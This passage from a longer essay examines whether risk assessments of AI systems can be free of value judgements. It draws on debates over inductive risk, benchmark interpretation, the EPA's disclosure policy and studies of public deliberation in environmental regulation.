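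Betz pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scale of probability words the previous section described. In a reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John argues that the panel still has to "translate" scientific claims. Even a careful range can mislead. The single clear accident in 400 simulations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 1.8% at 99%. A range wide enough to include every possibility would be useless, so the assessor has to choose which range to report.

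MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, offers a fuller defence of value-free risk assessment. He attributes the argument from inductive risk to an outdated picture in which an assessment can only answer "safe" or "unsafe". Under the Delaney Clause, for example, an American law on food additives, no additive that caused cancer in animals could count as safe. Chemists then found many more carcinogens in food than expected, some much more potent than others. The yes-or-no rule became unworkable, and regulators increasingly asked how large each risk was.

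In MacGillivray's scheme, assessors try only to make their estimates match reality. They vary their assumptions to see how much the result changes, compare several models, and use structured methods to combine expert opinions. The results then go into a decision analysis, a formal comparison of the options in which the values are explicit inputs. For the AI system, B and L would be inputs to this analysis, where anyone could change them, and would not affect how the assessor counted accidents. The scheme resembles the separation of assessment from management that the American committee proposed in 1983.

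One of his reasons is that an assessor who leans towards caution must know what people will do with the estimate. A government worried about floods can move a town, build levees or improve its evacuation plans. Overestimating the danger costs a lot if the town moves, and much less if officials only rewrite a plan. No single adjustment to the estimate is right for all three, and officials elsewhere may later reuse it for a purpose the assessor did not foresee.

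MacGillivray also complains that philosophers treat needless regulation as though it cost only companies money. Public money spent on an unnecessary flood barrier cannot pay for anything else, and some safety measures themselves cause deaths. The same is true of withholding an AI system that would have helped doctors. If those lost benefits raise B from 1 to 11 while L stays at 99, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. An assessor who is cautious about one kind of error is therefore not necessarily cautious overall.

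### Can a formal method remove the choice?

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that formal methods still leave choices to the analyst. An analyst who compares several models has to decide which ones to include and how many. MacGillivray wants predictions that are both informative and reliable, but these aims conflict because a more precise prediction is more useful but also more likely to be wrong. No formula determines how much precision to give up for reliability.

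Hicks and colleagues also dispute how defenders handle uncertainty about a probability. MacGillivray holds that this uncertainty can simply be combined into a single overall probability, as in the calculation that combined 0.25% and 1.25%. They answer that any stated probability is a further claim that could be wrong. An assessor can always look for another source of error, but has to stop somewhere.

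They are right that no method makes all these choices, but some of the choices may matter little. If the assessor were 65% confident in the lower count instead of 75%, the overall probability would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, still below one threshold and above the other. But MacGillivray concedes that analysts can rarely describe every uncertainty formally, and that they should spend effort in proportion to the problem. Somebody then has to judge how big the problem is, which depends partly on how bad the harm would be.

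Dressel imagines an ideal scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares most about advancing science. This scientist gives a weight, T, to the scientific benefits of each choice and 1 − T to its other effects. The scientist can set T to 1, which gives the other effects no weight, so Dressel concludes that Rudner was wrong to think that a perfect scientist must use moral values.

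But sometimes two choices are equally good for science. Dressel argues that the ideal scientist should then pick the one that does more good outside science rather than choose at random, since science loses nothing by it. Such ties may be fairly common in young fields and where the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Both conditions seem to hold for tests of advanced AI. Dressel does not think the ideal scientist should sacrifice scientific progress for other benefits, but this limit may not apply to safety assessors, because their main job is to inform a decision.

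### Whose values?

Often somebody other than the assessor decided years ago how cautious to be. Magnus describes a student who counts a result as significant when it passes the 5% level because the teacher said to. The student may never have heard of the balance between false alarms and missed effects. A physicist who buys a Geiger counter from a catalogue need not know what compromises its designers made, and a hospital technician can run a blood test correctly without knowing how its makers balanced the two kinds of error.

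Magnus argues that these results can reflect the values of an institution or of people in the past, though it would be odd to say that they reflect the values of the student, the physicist or the technician. Per Wikman-Svahn calls the persistence of such values "value inertia". It can expose people to risks that they would reject if they knew about them. An AI assessor who takes a pass mark from an old test may likewise produce results that reflect other people's values, so following the standard method is a poor reason to think that an assessment contains no value judgements.

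Such conventions can still be useful because they stop individual assessors from choosing whatever standard suits them. Sikorski (2024) warns in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that anyone who lets moral and political values help justify hypotheses must also accept some bad research practices as legitimate, including bias in favour of a study's funders.

Douglas's ban on treating wishes as evidence gives only partial protection. Suppose a sponsor would lose 1 unit if its safe product stayed off the market, and would have to pay for only 9 of the 99 units of harm if a dangerous one went on sale. Counting only its own losses, the sponsor would do better to sell whenever the probability of danger is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Counting everyone's losses lowers that threshold to 1%. The sponsor could therefore accept weaker evidence of safety without treating its wishes as evidence. A remedy has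 to address whose losses count as well as how people reason about them.

MacGillivray asks what authority scientists have to weigh such losses for everyone else. Hicks and colleagues agree that it would be undemocratic for scientists to impose their personal values, but they deny that this makes value-free science possible. Assessors could instead use values that the public or its representatives have endorsed, such as a regulator's legal duty to protect health. They compare the difficulty of doing this with that of obtaining informed consent in medical research. Patients may struggle to understand everything they agree to, but researchers responded with training, rules and review boards rather than abandoning consent.

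### What the two sides share

The dispute over "value-free" assessment is narrower than it sounds, because nobody in it thinks a company can decide whether to release a system on evidence alone. MacGillivray says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that all of risk analysis could be free of values, because people must choose which risks to study, which options to compare and how to value the consequences. His opponents agree that wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it, and that formal methods for handling uncertainty are valuable. Hicks and colleagues also accept that philosophers have relied too often on a crude contrast between public health and company profits.

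The two sides nearly agree about conventions. MacGillivray accepts that the bodies that set default rules could sensibly weigh the consequences of errors, since they have more time, expertise and authority than a single analyst. Hicks and colleagues also want institutions to support these choices. The main remaining disagreement is about what an assessor should do with limited evidence and no rule to follow. Douglas would have the assessor consider the harm from each possible mistake, while MacGillivray would have the assessor report the most accurate estimate possible and its uncertainty. MacGillivray's advice is better when a range is enough for the decision, because it leaves more to the people who must decide. But an assessor who has to commit to one method or one reading of the data will find Douglas's advice hard to avoid.

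Some engineers think values play an even larger part than this. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue that risk analysis is political in the sense that it helps settle how people live together, not that engineers favour a party. They accept that hazards are real and that probabilities can describe uncertainty rigorously. A chemical store can explode whether or not anyone has analysed it. But an analyst could also study the same store as a threat to groundwater or to its neighbours' long-term health, and the properties of the chemicals do not determine which of these dangers matters most.

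Assessors usually ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Troxell and colleagues would also ask who bears the harm, how it is spread over time, whether people consented to it or have any control over it, and whether there may be kinds of harm that nobody can yet list. They use AI as an example because its worst effects may be gradual and hard to count.

MacGillivray could accept most of this, because he already treats the framing of a risk as a matter of values. But Troxell and colleagues reject the idea that questions of framing are separate from the technical work. They offer no trial showing that assessments with the extra questions lead to better decisions. Still, unlike Rudner's, their argument does not depend on uncertainty, because even an assessor who knew every probability exactly would have to decide which harms to put in the report.

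### From a test score to a verdict

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that bolder conclusions need more of them.

Suppose a model completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks. Anyone can check that score of 2%, whatever their values. To conclude that the model would do equally badly on new tasks of the same kind, an assessor must assume that the 100 tasks are a fair sample and that the model did not train on them. To conclude that it is bad at hacking in general, the assessor must also assume that the tasks represent hacking well. To call it safe to release, the assessor also needs a rule for deciding what to do with a model that is bad at hacking. Mistaking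 a capable hacker for a weak one may do far more harm than misreporting a model's rank on a leaderboard, so the conclusion that a model is weak at hacking needs stronger evidence than a claim about its rank.

These assumptions can fail even on famous tests. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, became known for showing rapid progress in computer vision. When researchers built a new version using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. So the scores were a better guide to which model was best than to how often any model would be right. The scoring rule was also odd. A model could make five guesses, so it would get full marks for answering "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" when shown a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

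Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Rudner's and Douglas's argument to another benchmark, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers submitted 160 models that used data from more than 4,200 families to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether someone would be laid off.

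Governments that wrongly conclude such outcomes are unpredictable may miss a chance to make their policies more effective and consistent, while those that wrongly conclude the outcomes are highly predictable may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that weighing these errors inevitably involves value judgements. They conclude only that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, partly because the survey had nearly 13,000 variables but relatively few families.

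They also preserve part of Jeffrey's division of labour by separating interpreting a score from acting on it. A correct interpretation does not by itself justify a decision. A rule for acting on scores should reflect the costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly and avoid damaging side effects. But they add that the consequences of both interpreting and using a score should affect how much evidence people demand.

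Neither of their cases is a safety test, and tests of large language models may leave more room for judgement. "Hacking" or "legal reasoning" is harder to define than naming the object in a picture, and researchers do not yet have a good theory of how such abilities work. Without one, an assessor has less basis for deciding whether a low score is due to a weak model or a poor test.

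## Does it help to state the value judgements openly?

Even if assessors cannot keep every value judgement out of their work, they can tell readers which ones they made. The invented team put the yearly chance of the hospital attack at 1% by assuming that criminals would do ten times better than its testers. A reader who knows this and thinks the assumption is too pessimistic can divide by ten to get 0.1%. If the team had reported only that the risk was "low", the reader could not separate its evidence from its caution.

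Openness also leaves decisions with the people responsible for them. Managers who know how much the estimate depends on that assumption can keep it, replace it or pay for longer tests. If they see only the final figure, the team has made that choice for them, perhaps without their realising it.

People also need to know about an assumption before they can challenge it. A soil scientist from Cumbria might have corrected the official forecast after Chernobyl if they had known that it assumed clay soil. The philosopher Kevin Elliott argues in *Rather Than Being Free of Values, Good Science Is Transparent About Them* that openness helps people tell well-supported conclusions from weaker ones.

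These benefits depend on what the assessor discloses. Readers can recalculate an estimate and dispute the assumption behind it if the assessor writes, "We assumed that criminals would do ten times better than our testers, which raised the estimate from 0.1% to 1%." A statement like "We put public safety first" gives them nothing to recalculate and little to dispute.

### Practical objections

Assessors may not know their own values, but they can still describe their choices, which takes much less self-knowledge than describing their motives. The student in Magnus's example could not name the value behind the 5% significance level, but could report using it and say whether the result would have been significant at 1%. Assessors can't report choices they didn't notice making, so they also need a standard list of questions and an outsider to look for gaps.

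Another worry is that an assessment can contain hundreds of small choices, and few people will read a list of them all. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder, among others, doubts that full disclosure is practical. Assessors can solve much of this problem by ranking the choices by their effect on the result and printing the top few beside the conclusion. GAO's *Chemical Risk Assessment*, a 2001 survey of four federal agencies by the US Congress's audit office, describes something similar at the Food and Drug Administration, where officials said they disclose the assumptions with the greatest impact and state whether those assumptions are conservative. The full list can go in an appendix, where a journalist or a rival expert may find a problem and warn others.

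Some details would help criminals. If the team explained how one attempt in a hundred got past the safeguards, others could copy it. The team can usually state its assumption without describing the method, but sometimes the assumption itself is useful to attackers. Readers should know about a value-laden choice such as "We did not test attacks on water systems, because we thought them unlikely", but attackers would also learn from it where the company has not looked.

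*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for such cases. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert records who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether removing some details would be enough, who may still have access, and when to reconsider. Its members then sign and publish a short notice that they have withheld something. Anyone can contest the decision, and at least half of the people who hear the challenge must be new to the case. Readers would at least know that something was missing and whom to ask about it.

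### Does openness cost trust?

Stephen John, who criticised Betz's use of the IPCC as an example, objects more fundamentally in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*. He uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. In his view, openness does not necessarily make people more willing to accept scientific results, because many imagine that good scientists work without any values. If they find out how researchers actually reached a sound result, they may mistake it for a biased one and reject it.

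If John is right, openness could lead a hospital to ignore a well-founded warning about an AI system because the assessors had admitted to making assumptions. But his argument requires experts to decide what other people can cope with, and experts have judged this badly before. Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that their patients would kill themselves. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

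Concealment is also risky because people may discover it. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), a commentary rather than an experiment, argues that trust erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts more of John's argument. It concludes that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so lying is currently the best way to increase trust. Instead of lying, it recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

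More trust is not always better, however. Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, defends a moderate form of openness because it can help people trust the experts who deserve it. If a company left out a harm that a reader cares about, the reader should trust its rating less, so a disclosure that lowers their trust for this reason has succeeded.

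In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) also tested how openness about values affects trust. They ran two online experiments with American adults about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose safety scientists dispute. In the first, 494 people saw the last slide of a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. In one version of the slide, Spence also stated that economic growth should be a top national priority. In another, Spence said this of public health, and in a third, Spence mentioned no values. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate Spence's qualities, such as honesty and competence, and how far they would trust Spence to do things like report research fairly.

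On the trust scale, Spence scored 0.89 points lower after mentioning economic growth than after mentioning no values, and 0.46 points lower after mentioning public health. The conclusion mattered more, as finding BPA harmful raised Spence's score by 1.33 points. The largest drop, 1.64 points, was among people who put public health first, when Spence valued growth and declared BPA harmless. When Spence found BPA harmful, the same group trusted Spence 0.92 points less if Spence also put public health first than if Spence mentioned no values. No group trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value.

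In the second experiment, 482 other people saw Spence recommend stricter or looser regulation of BPA. Mentioning growth lowered trust by 1.05 points, but mentioning public health had no statistically significant effect. People may accept some values more readily in a recommendation than in a finding. Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory, partly because their volunteers were younger, more educated and more liberal than the American public. Some of the groups they compared had fewer than 100 people.

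In October 2021 two other researchers repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults, using an established questionnaire about experts' trustworthiness. Spence's average rating was 4.94 out of 7 with a stated value and 5.05 without one. After adjusting for Spence's conclusion, they estimated that stating a value lowered the rating by 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.28 to a rise of 0.04. The same analysis of the 2017 data gave a drop of 0.52. A small drop remains possible, but the newer, larger study is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the first study found.

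The choice of value affected Spence's rating more than whether Spence stated one. Spence scored about 0.65 points higher after endorsing public health than after endorsing growth. Since equal numbers of people saw each statement, the figures imply that endorsing public health raised the rating by roughly 0.2 points compared with stating no value, while endorsing growth lowered it by roughly 0.45. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have made people used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. After controlling for which value Spence stated, they found no evidence that people preferred a scientist who shared their values. The sample also leaned left, with 574 liberals and 248 conservatives.

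Neither study tested the disclosure that would be most useful in a safety assessment, which is an explanation of how a value judgement affected the finding. Spence only gave an opinion about national priorities, so readers could not recalculate the finding using different values. Spence was also an individual, not a company with a product to sell. The researchers measured people's opinions of Spence, but not whether they understood the finding better or made better decisions. Participants who saw no values never learned that Spence had hidden any, so the results cannot show how much trust an assessor loses when people discover the concealment.

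### Strategic statements and public defaults

The first experiment also suggests how a company could exploit a general statement of values. Ratings fell less often when Spence's conclusion went against the stated value than when it agreed with it. A company that wants to release a model might therefore say that it is very cautious and then report, apparently against that inclination, that the model is safe. It could also disclose a harmless choice and leave out the baseline that made the reported risk look small. Regulators have similar temptations. Legal scholars have accused American agencies of presenting policy choices as science, and of exaggerating the limits of science so that they could adopt the policies they wanted.

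This is harder when someone other than the assessor fixes the list of choices that every assessment must cover, or when assessors report the result that each alternative would have produced. An outsider with access to the data can check these results, which nobody can easily do with a claim about motives.

Schroeder would go further and have scientists rely on publicly endorsed values instead of their own, an option that Hicks and colleagues raised in their reply to MacGillivray. Assessors who do this do not need to disclose their personal values. Readers do not have to study each assessor's beliefs, and they can compare reports that use the same values. People who distrust AI companies would also have more reason to accept a limit set by a legislature than one a company set for itself.

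But mandates are broad. The invented team cannot tell from a legal duty to protect health whether criminals will do ten times better than its testers or only twice as well. A regulator could settle the question with a more specific default, but readers would still need to know about the default. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, assumes by default that a chemical that harms laboratory animals may also harm people. In a 2006 report on the agency, GAO noted that independent reviewers thought such defaults were reasonable. The reviewers still wanted the agency to explain the scientific and policy basis of each default, make clear when it was using one, and say when it would depart from one.

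Public bodies also differ in their methods and in what they are trying to find out. In its 2001 survey, GAO gave the example of methylene chloride, which the workplace safety agency might class as a significant hazard and the environmental agency as a low one when ranking polluted sites. A reader who saw only one of those labels could easily misapply it. Citizens who opposed the official default may also reasonably want to see the result without it. Under Schroeder's proposal, assessors therefore still have to describe their choices, though they don't have to describe themselves. They should use a legitimate public default for the main result if one exists, and say so. Otherwise they have to make their own choice and should disclose it.

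### The EPA's rule of 1995

American regulators have tried a disclosure rule of this kind. Under the EPA's (1995) risk characterisation policy, every risk assessment that supports an agency decision should include a clear and transparent risk characterisation. At each step, assessors ask what uncertainties and what the agency calls "science policy choices" are involved. They should also state how confident they are, identify all the major uncertainties and comment on the influence of each.

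An outline that the EPA issued with the policy turns this into specific questions. Did the assessors use data from the most sensitive species or an average of all species? Did they exclude any studies, and why? Could they have used another equally plausible model? For each main part of the analysis, they should list the alternatives they evaluated and explain their choice. Under the policy, assessors should also describe risk in more than one way, because many people had confused a one-in-a-million risk for an average person with the same risk for the most exposed person.

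Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, told staff to expect more challenges, "particularly at first", but thought openness would lead to better decisions and more public support. Because outsiders would question the agency's assumptions, Browner also wanted staff to make them consistent across programmes and keep them within a "zone of reasonableness". If staff took this seriously, openness could improve an assessment before outsiders read it.

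The policy has two limits that matter for AI. It keeps risk characterisation separate from risk management, so assessors need not explain why a risk should be considered acceptable, but a company that calls a risk "low" is often making that judgement too. The policy is also not binding. It creates no legal rights, and outsiders cannot use a departure from it as a legitimate reason to delay a decision.

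There is little evidence on how well the EPA complied. In 2001 GAO described the agencies' procedures but said it had not checked how well they followed them. In 2006 GAO reported that the EPA had issued further guidance on uncertainty and that, according to the agency, most of its toxicity assessments gave reasons for the safety margins they used. But the EPA still typically expressed a risk as a single number instead of a range. In 2021 PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, publicised an outside review of the agency's work on chemicals. The reviewers had concluded that the transparency of the whole evaluation process was "compromised across all of its elements". That review covered only one programme, and PEER had picked out its harshest lines. Still, these reports suggest that the agency found it easier to write guidance on openness than to follow it. No one seems to have counted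 how many assessments met the 1995 policy, so its effect on them is unknown.

### Rewriting "low risk"

Suppose the invented company's report says only: "The model poses a low risk." A version that shows the value judgements might read:

> We estimate that misuse of this model would cause 20 deaths a year on average. This figure combines a 1% yearly chance of an attack on hospital computers that kills 1,000 people with a 0.001% chance of an engineered disease that kills 1,000,000. We assumed that criminals would get past our safeguards ten times as often as our testers did, because we would rather overestimate this danger than underestimate it. If they did only as well as our testers, the average would be 11. We counted all deaths equally and left out fraud, bad medical advice and lost jobs. We did not subtract harm that other companies' models would cause anyway. We call the risk low because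 20 is below the limit of 25 that our board set before testing began. The board believed that the model's benefits to medicine justified a risk of that size.

Most companies would be uncomfortable publishing this, but it lets readers object that 25 deaths is too many or that the team should have counted fraud. The separate probabilities matter as much as the average, because nobody would die in most years but a million people might in a very bad one.

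A prose statement like this is the easiest format to read, but it can easily be vague. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Nine discussed their limitations, but only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured lists of uncertainties. These samples are tiny, and only one person coded the ten alignment papers, but the results suggest that researchers often admit limitations without giving readers much information they can use.

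A table of assumptions makes gaps easier to see. The table below covers the three things GAO found the agencies thought important to disclose: the most influential choices, the reasons for them and the effect of the alternatives.

| What the team chose | Why | What an alternative would do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals do ten times better than testers | An underestimate seemed worse than an overestimate | If they do only as well as testers, the average falls from 20 deaths to 11 |
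| Count two kinds of attack | The company already had tests for them | Adding fraud and bad advice would raise the total by an unknown amount |
| Count every death equally | The team saw no agreed reason to do otherwise | With a power of 1.2, the disease counts four times as much as the hospital attack |
| Do not subtract other companies' risk | The public faces the total danger | The figure could fall close to zero if criminals can easily switch models |
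| Accept up to 25 deaths a year | The board's view of the benefits | With a limit of 15, the company would withhold the model |

The company could also show its conclusion under several value settings, which saves readers from doing the sums:

| Highest acceptable average | If criminals match the testers (11 deaths) | If they do ten times better (20 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths a year | Withhold | Withhold |
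| 15 deaths a year | Release | Withhold |
| 25 deaths a year | Release | Release |

This shows that the dispute about criminals' skill matters only to people whose limit is between 11 and 20. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five choices with two options each would give 32 results, so the team has to decide which ones to print, and a company could pick those that favour release. The team should therefore vary the choices that change the decision and put the others in the table of assumptions.

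These formats do not specify how much of the underlying evidence to publish. Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels for deciding this. At the first and most open level, researchers publish their code, data and overall results with a summary of the uncertainties. At the second, they remove dangerous details and record why. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders. At the fourth, they delay publication but immediately announce that the material exists and explain why they are withholding it.

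The ladder covers research materials rather than value judgements, so a company could follow it and never explain what it means by "low". But if the invented company used it together with the rewritten statement, it could publish its estimates, remove the successful attack from the published test records, and show the full records to vetted testers. It would have little reason to restrict its assumptions about criminals or its limit of 25 deaths, because knowing them would not help anyone carry out an attack.

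## What does deliberation with affected people add?

Readers see the invented company's rewritten statement only after the team has finished its assessment. People whom the model might harm could take part earlier, while the team is still deciding what to study and what to assume. The fullest proposal for this is in *Understanding Risk* (Stern and Fineberg, eds., 1996), the National Research Council committee report whose examples of coal mining and radioactive caesium appeared above.

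The committee's sponsors, mostly federal agencies, first asked how to translate finished risk assessments into a form that decision-makers and the public could use. The 17 members took on a wider task because they thought even a clear summary was useless if the assessment had answered the wrong question.

The federal government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste might leak from Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it wanted to bury the country's most radioactive waste. Many Nevadans had other questions, such as why their state should take the waste when it had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nuclear test site. Nobody had made a convincing case that the country already needed a permanent store, since regulators considered storage on the surface safe well into the next century. More research on leaks could not show whether Nevada should take the waste or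 whether a permanent store was needed yet.

The committee's remedy was to combine analysis with deliberation. Analysis uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation is any process in which people raise issues and consider them together, whether they are trying to agree or to win an argument. In an analytic-deliberative process, people discuss what the analysts should study, and the analysts' results give them new things to discuss.

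The National Academies committee gave three reasons for including affected people: in a democracy they have a right to a say in public decisions, they may know things that the experts don't, and they may be more willing to accept a decision they helped to shape. Their knowledge could improve an assessment even if taking part didn't make them more willing to accept the decision.

### The process step by step

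The responsible organisation's own staff start with a diagnosis of how much deliberation the decision needs. They ask who is exposed to the hazard, how well scientists understand it, what the law requires, who is likely to object, and how much time and money they have. The National Research Council's *Implementing the New Approach* recommends informal contact with affected people even at this stage, and treats the resulting plan as provisional.

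The right amount of deliberation varies widely between decisions. Building a permanent store for nuclear waste is a one-off decision with very wide effects, so it may need broad participation at every step. Decisions such as whether to accept a blood donor are too routine for a public meeting each time, so the committee suggests that a broad group help design the standard procedure and review it from time to time.

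Next, the participants formulate the problem. A town with overflowing landfills could describe its problem as too much waste, too little recycling or too little space for rubbish. Waste haulers usually prefer the last description because it leads to more landfill rather than less waste. The committee thought it essential to represent affected people at this step, since later analysis can compare only the solutions that the chosen description allows.

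The participants also need to agree on how they will work. At Hanford, a contaminated site in Washington State where the government had made material for nuclear weapons, organisers interviewed each prospective member of a working group about what would make the process succeed and who else should join. The group wrote its own charter and listed the information it needed, and expert teams gave 34 presentations in response. A year after the group disbanded, officials called it back to check that they had understood its recommendations.

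Deliberation with affected people lets the participants choose which options and outcomes to study. The National Research Council's *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* gives the hypothetical example of a state that may require homeowners to remove radon, a radioactive gas, from their well water before selling a house. Analysts can estimate how many people the gas harms and whether most of them are poor. Farmers might ask about the effects on their animals, which the analysts may not have considered. Preliminary estimates can then show which of these concerns are large enough to deserve a full study.

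Scientists do most of the information gathering, but other people can correct their assumptions. Coal miners and air traffic controllers, for example, know how people in their jobs actually behave. Affected people can also change a judgement about which mistake is worse, which is a question of inductive risk. Delaying a new drug may protect most patients but kill someone who has no other treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration had become cautious about new clinical trials after drugs that came close to approval proved to have unacceptable side effects. AIDS activists and doctors persuaded the agency that some of its usual assumptions did not fit AIDS drugs, and it introduced faster procedures for certain situations.

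Finally, the participants bring the findings together. The committee describes a method that the sociologist Ortwin Renn and colleagues used in Europe to help with decisions such as where to put waste facilities. Interest groups first list the options and everything they care about, without having to agree. Technical experts then estimate how each option would affect each of the things the groups care about, discuss their differences and revise their estimates. A panel of citizens, sometimes chosen at random, then hears from experts who disagree, questions them and recommends a decision. The panel doesn't need a single official summary of the risk because its members can keep asking questions until they are satisfied.

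By default, officials, scientists and affected people all take part throughout. They need not all attend in person. Representatives can speak for a large group, and somebody has to speak for children and future generations. But the National Research Council's *Principles for Risk Characterization* puts the burden of justification on those who want to restrict participation.

### A negotiation over drinking water

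The National Research Council's *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization* describes a negotiation that shows how well deliberation with affected people can work and how easily someone can undo it. Water suppliers add chlorine to kill dangerous microbes, but it also reacts with natural organic matter in the water, and some of the by-products cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had promised in a legal settlement to propose limits on these by-products by June 1994, but it had so little data that it expected a court challenge to any rule. In 1992 it decided to negotiate a rule with the groups most likely to object.

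An outside firm interviewed more than 40 agencies, water suppliers, environmental groups, consumer groups and equipment makers to find out who should join the negotiations. The EPA proposed 17 negotiators and added another after public comment. The chlorine industry also wanted a seat. It had useful knowledge but a strong interest in keeping chlorine as the main disinfectant. The organisers gave it a place among the technical advisers but not on the negotiating committee. They also provided three experts to help negotiators whose organisations had none.

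The EPA saw the problem as a trade-off, since less chlorine would mean fewer by-products but more microbes. Some negotiators disagreed, arguing that suppliers could reduce the by-products without giving up disinfection if they first removed the organic matter, by filtering the water or protecting the land it drained from. The group asked for evidence, and 23 specialists presented it at a workshop. New data suggested that protecting the land would help but would not be enough.

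The negotiators never settled on one description of the problem, but they agreed that a good rule should protect health (including that of especially vulnerable people), treat communities fairly, be affordable and be easy to explain. They made these value judgements openly before they compared any rules.

The values then led to new technical questions. To judge fairness, for instance, the negotiators needed to know how dirty each community's water was before treatment. If a rule requires every supplier to remove 99.99% of viruses, a town whose untreated water contains 10,000 viruses in a given volume will have one left, while a town that starts with 10 million will have 1,000 left and so be much less protected. The negotiators asked their advisers how much the quality of untreated water varied across the country, but good national figures did not exist. Without them, the advisers also could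 not estimate what each treatment would cost the nation.

The group responded by proposing a rule that required large suppliers to collect the missing data. It also proposed a rule on treating the water source and provisional limits on by-products, which negotiators would revise in a second round a few years later. Members who wanted stricter limits feared that the others would not return for that round. They insisted that the proposal for the second round include very low limits, so that everyone would have a reason to come back.

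One negotiator, who represented small, mostly rural water suppliers, had already left. The suppliers worried about the cost and had never accepted that the country needed a rule. When the others rejected his proposals, he decided that his members would do better by lobbying Congress. In 1994 the Senate passed amendments that would have eased the burden on small suppliers, but the bill later failed for unrelated reasons. The committee warned that such manoeuvres can make people who joined reluctantly even less willing to trust the next process.

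The negotiation changed what the EPA studied and proposed. It also led a water industry foundation to provide several million dollars for research, and the EPA matched that amount. The proposals were still under review when the committee wrote, so it is unknown whether the negotiation made drinking water safer than an ordinary rule would have.

### Does participation improve decisions?

In 1996 the committee had little evidence beyond cases like this one, and it acknowledged in *Deliberation* (National Research Council, 1996) that agencies rarely reported how their attempts at deliberation had gone. *The Effects of Public Participation* (National Research Council, 2008) reviewed hundreds of cases and concluded that environmental decisions with more participation had better results on average, but that some had turned out worse than they would have with less.

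In the largest study in the review, Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford rated 239 cases on five goals, such as improving the substance of the decision and building trust. They rated fewer than a quarter of the processes based on public meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations, which involve more intensive discussion. But they noted that negotiators sometimes reach agreement by leaving out awkward people or issues, so a process can look better to its participants than to everyone else.

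Laura Langbein used answers from 152 participants to compare eight negotiated EPA rules with six made in the usual way. Participants in the negotiations gave better ratings on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the scientific analysis. However, the negotiated rules led to just as many lawsuits, even though avoiding court was one of the main reasons for negotiating.

Much of this research relies on participants' opinions of the process, and someone who enjoyed being consulted may rate the science more highly without having checked it. A comparison of 30 river estuaries suggests that this reliance on opinion matters. People involved in the 20 estuaries with a federally supported participatory programme rated their policies as more effective and fairer than people in the other ten rated theirs, but they scored lower on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on harder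 problems, or changing people's behaviour may be harder than changing their opinions. The panel also warned that researchers who like participation may be more likely to study it.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a space mission. Some read that experts had planned the mission, and others that the public had helped. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the generator's risks similarly. So participation can make a decision more acceptable even to people who did not take part. But both groups judged the same decision, and only the account of how it was made differed, so a company could get the same benefit from a consultation that changed nothing.

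Some evidence suggests that discussion improves people's reasoning. In another experiment, researchers asked people how much they would pay to plant trees that offset carbon emissions. Some answered a survey alone, and others first joined a structured small-group discussion. Those in the discussions considered more issues, and their existing attitudes had less influence on their answers. The average amount they would pay stayed the same.

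The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues have tested longer discussions, called deliberative polls. They survey a random sample of people about a policy, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts, and then survey them again. Participants learned facts and changed their minds, and those who learned most changed their views most. They did not reliably move towards agreement, though they became more consistent in how they ranked the options. A developer could use such a poll in a safety assessment to learn which disagreements remain once people understand the subject.

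In Beierle and Cayford's cases, public involvement processes that scored well on the substance of the decision also tended to score well on trust and on resolving conflict, with a typical correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this correlation may come from raters who liked one aspect of a case and scored the rest higher as a result. Still, it doesn't support critics' common fear that public involvement makes decisions more popular but less sound.

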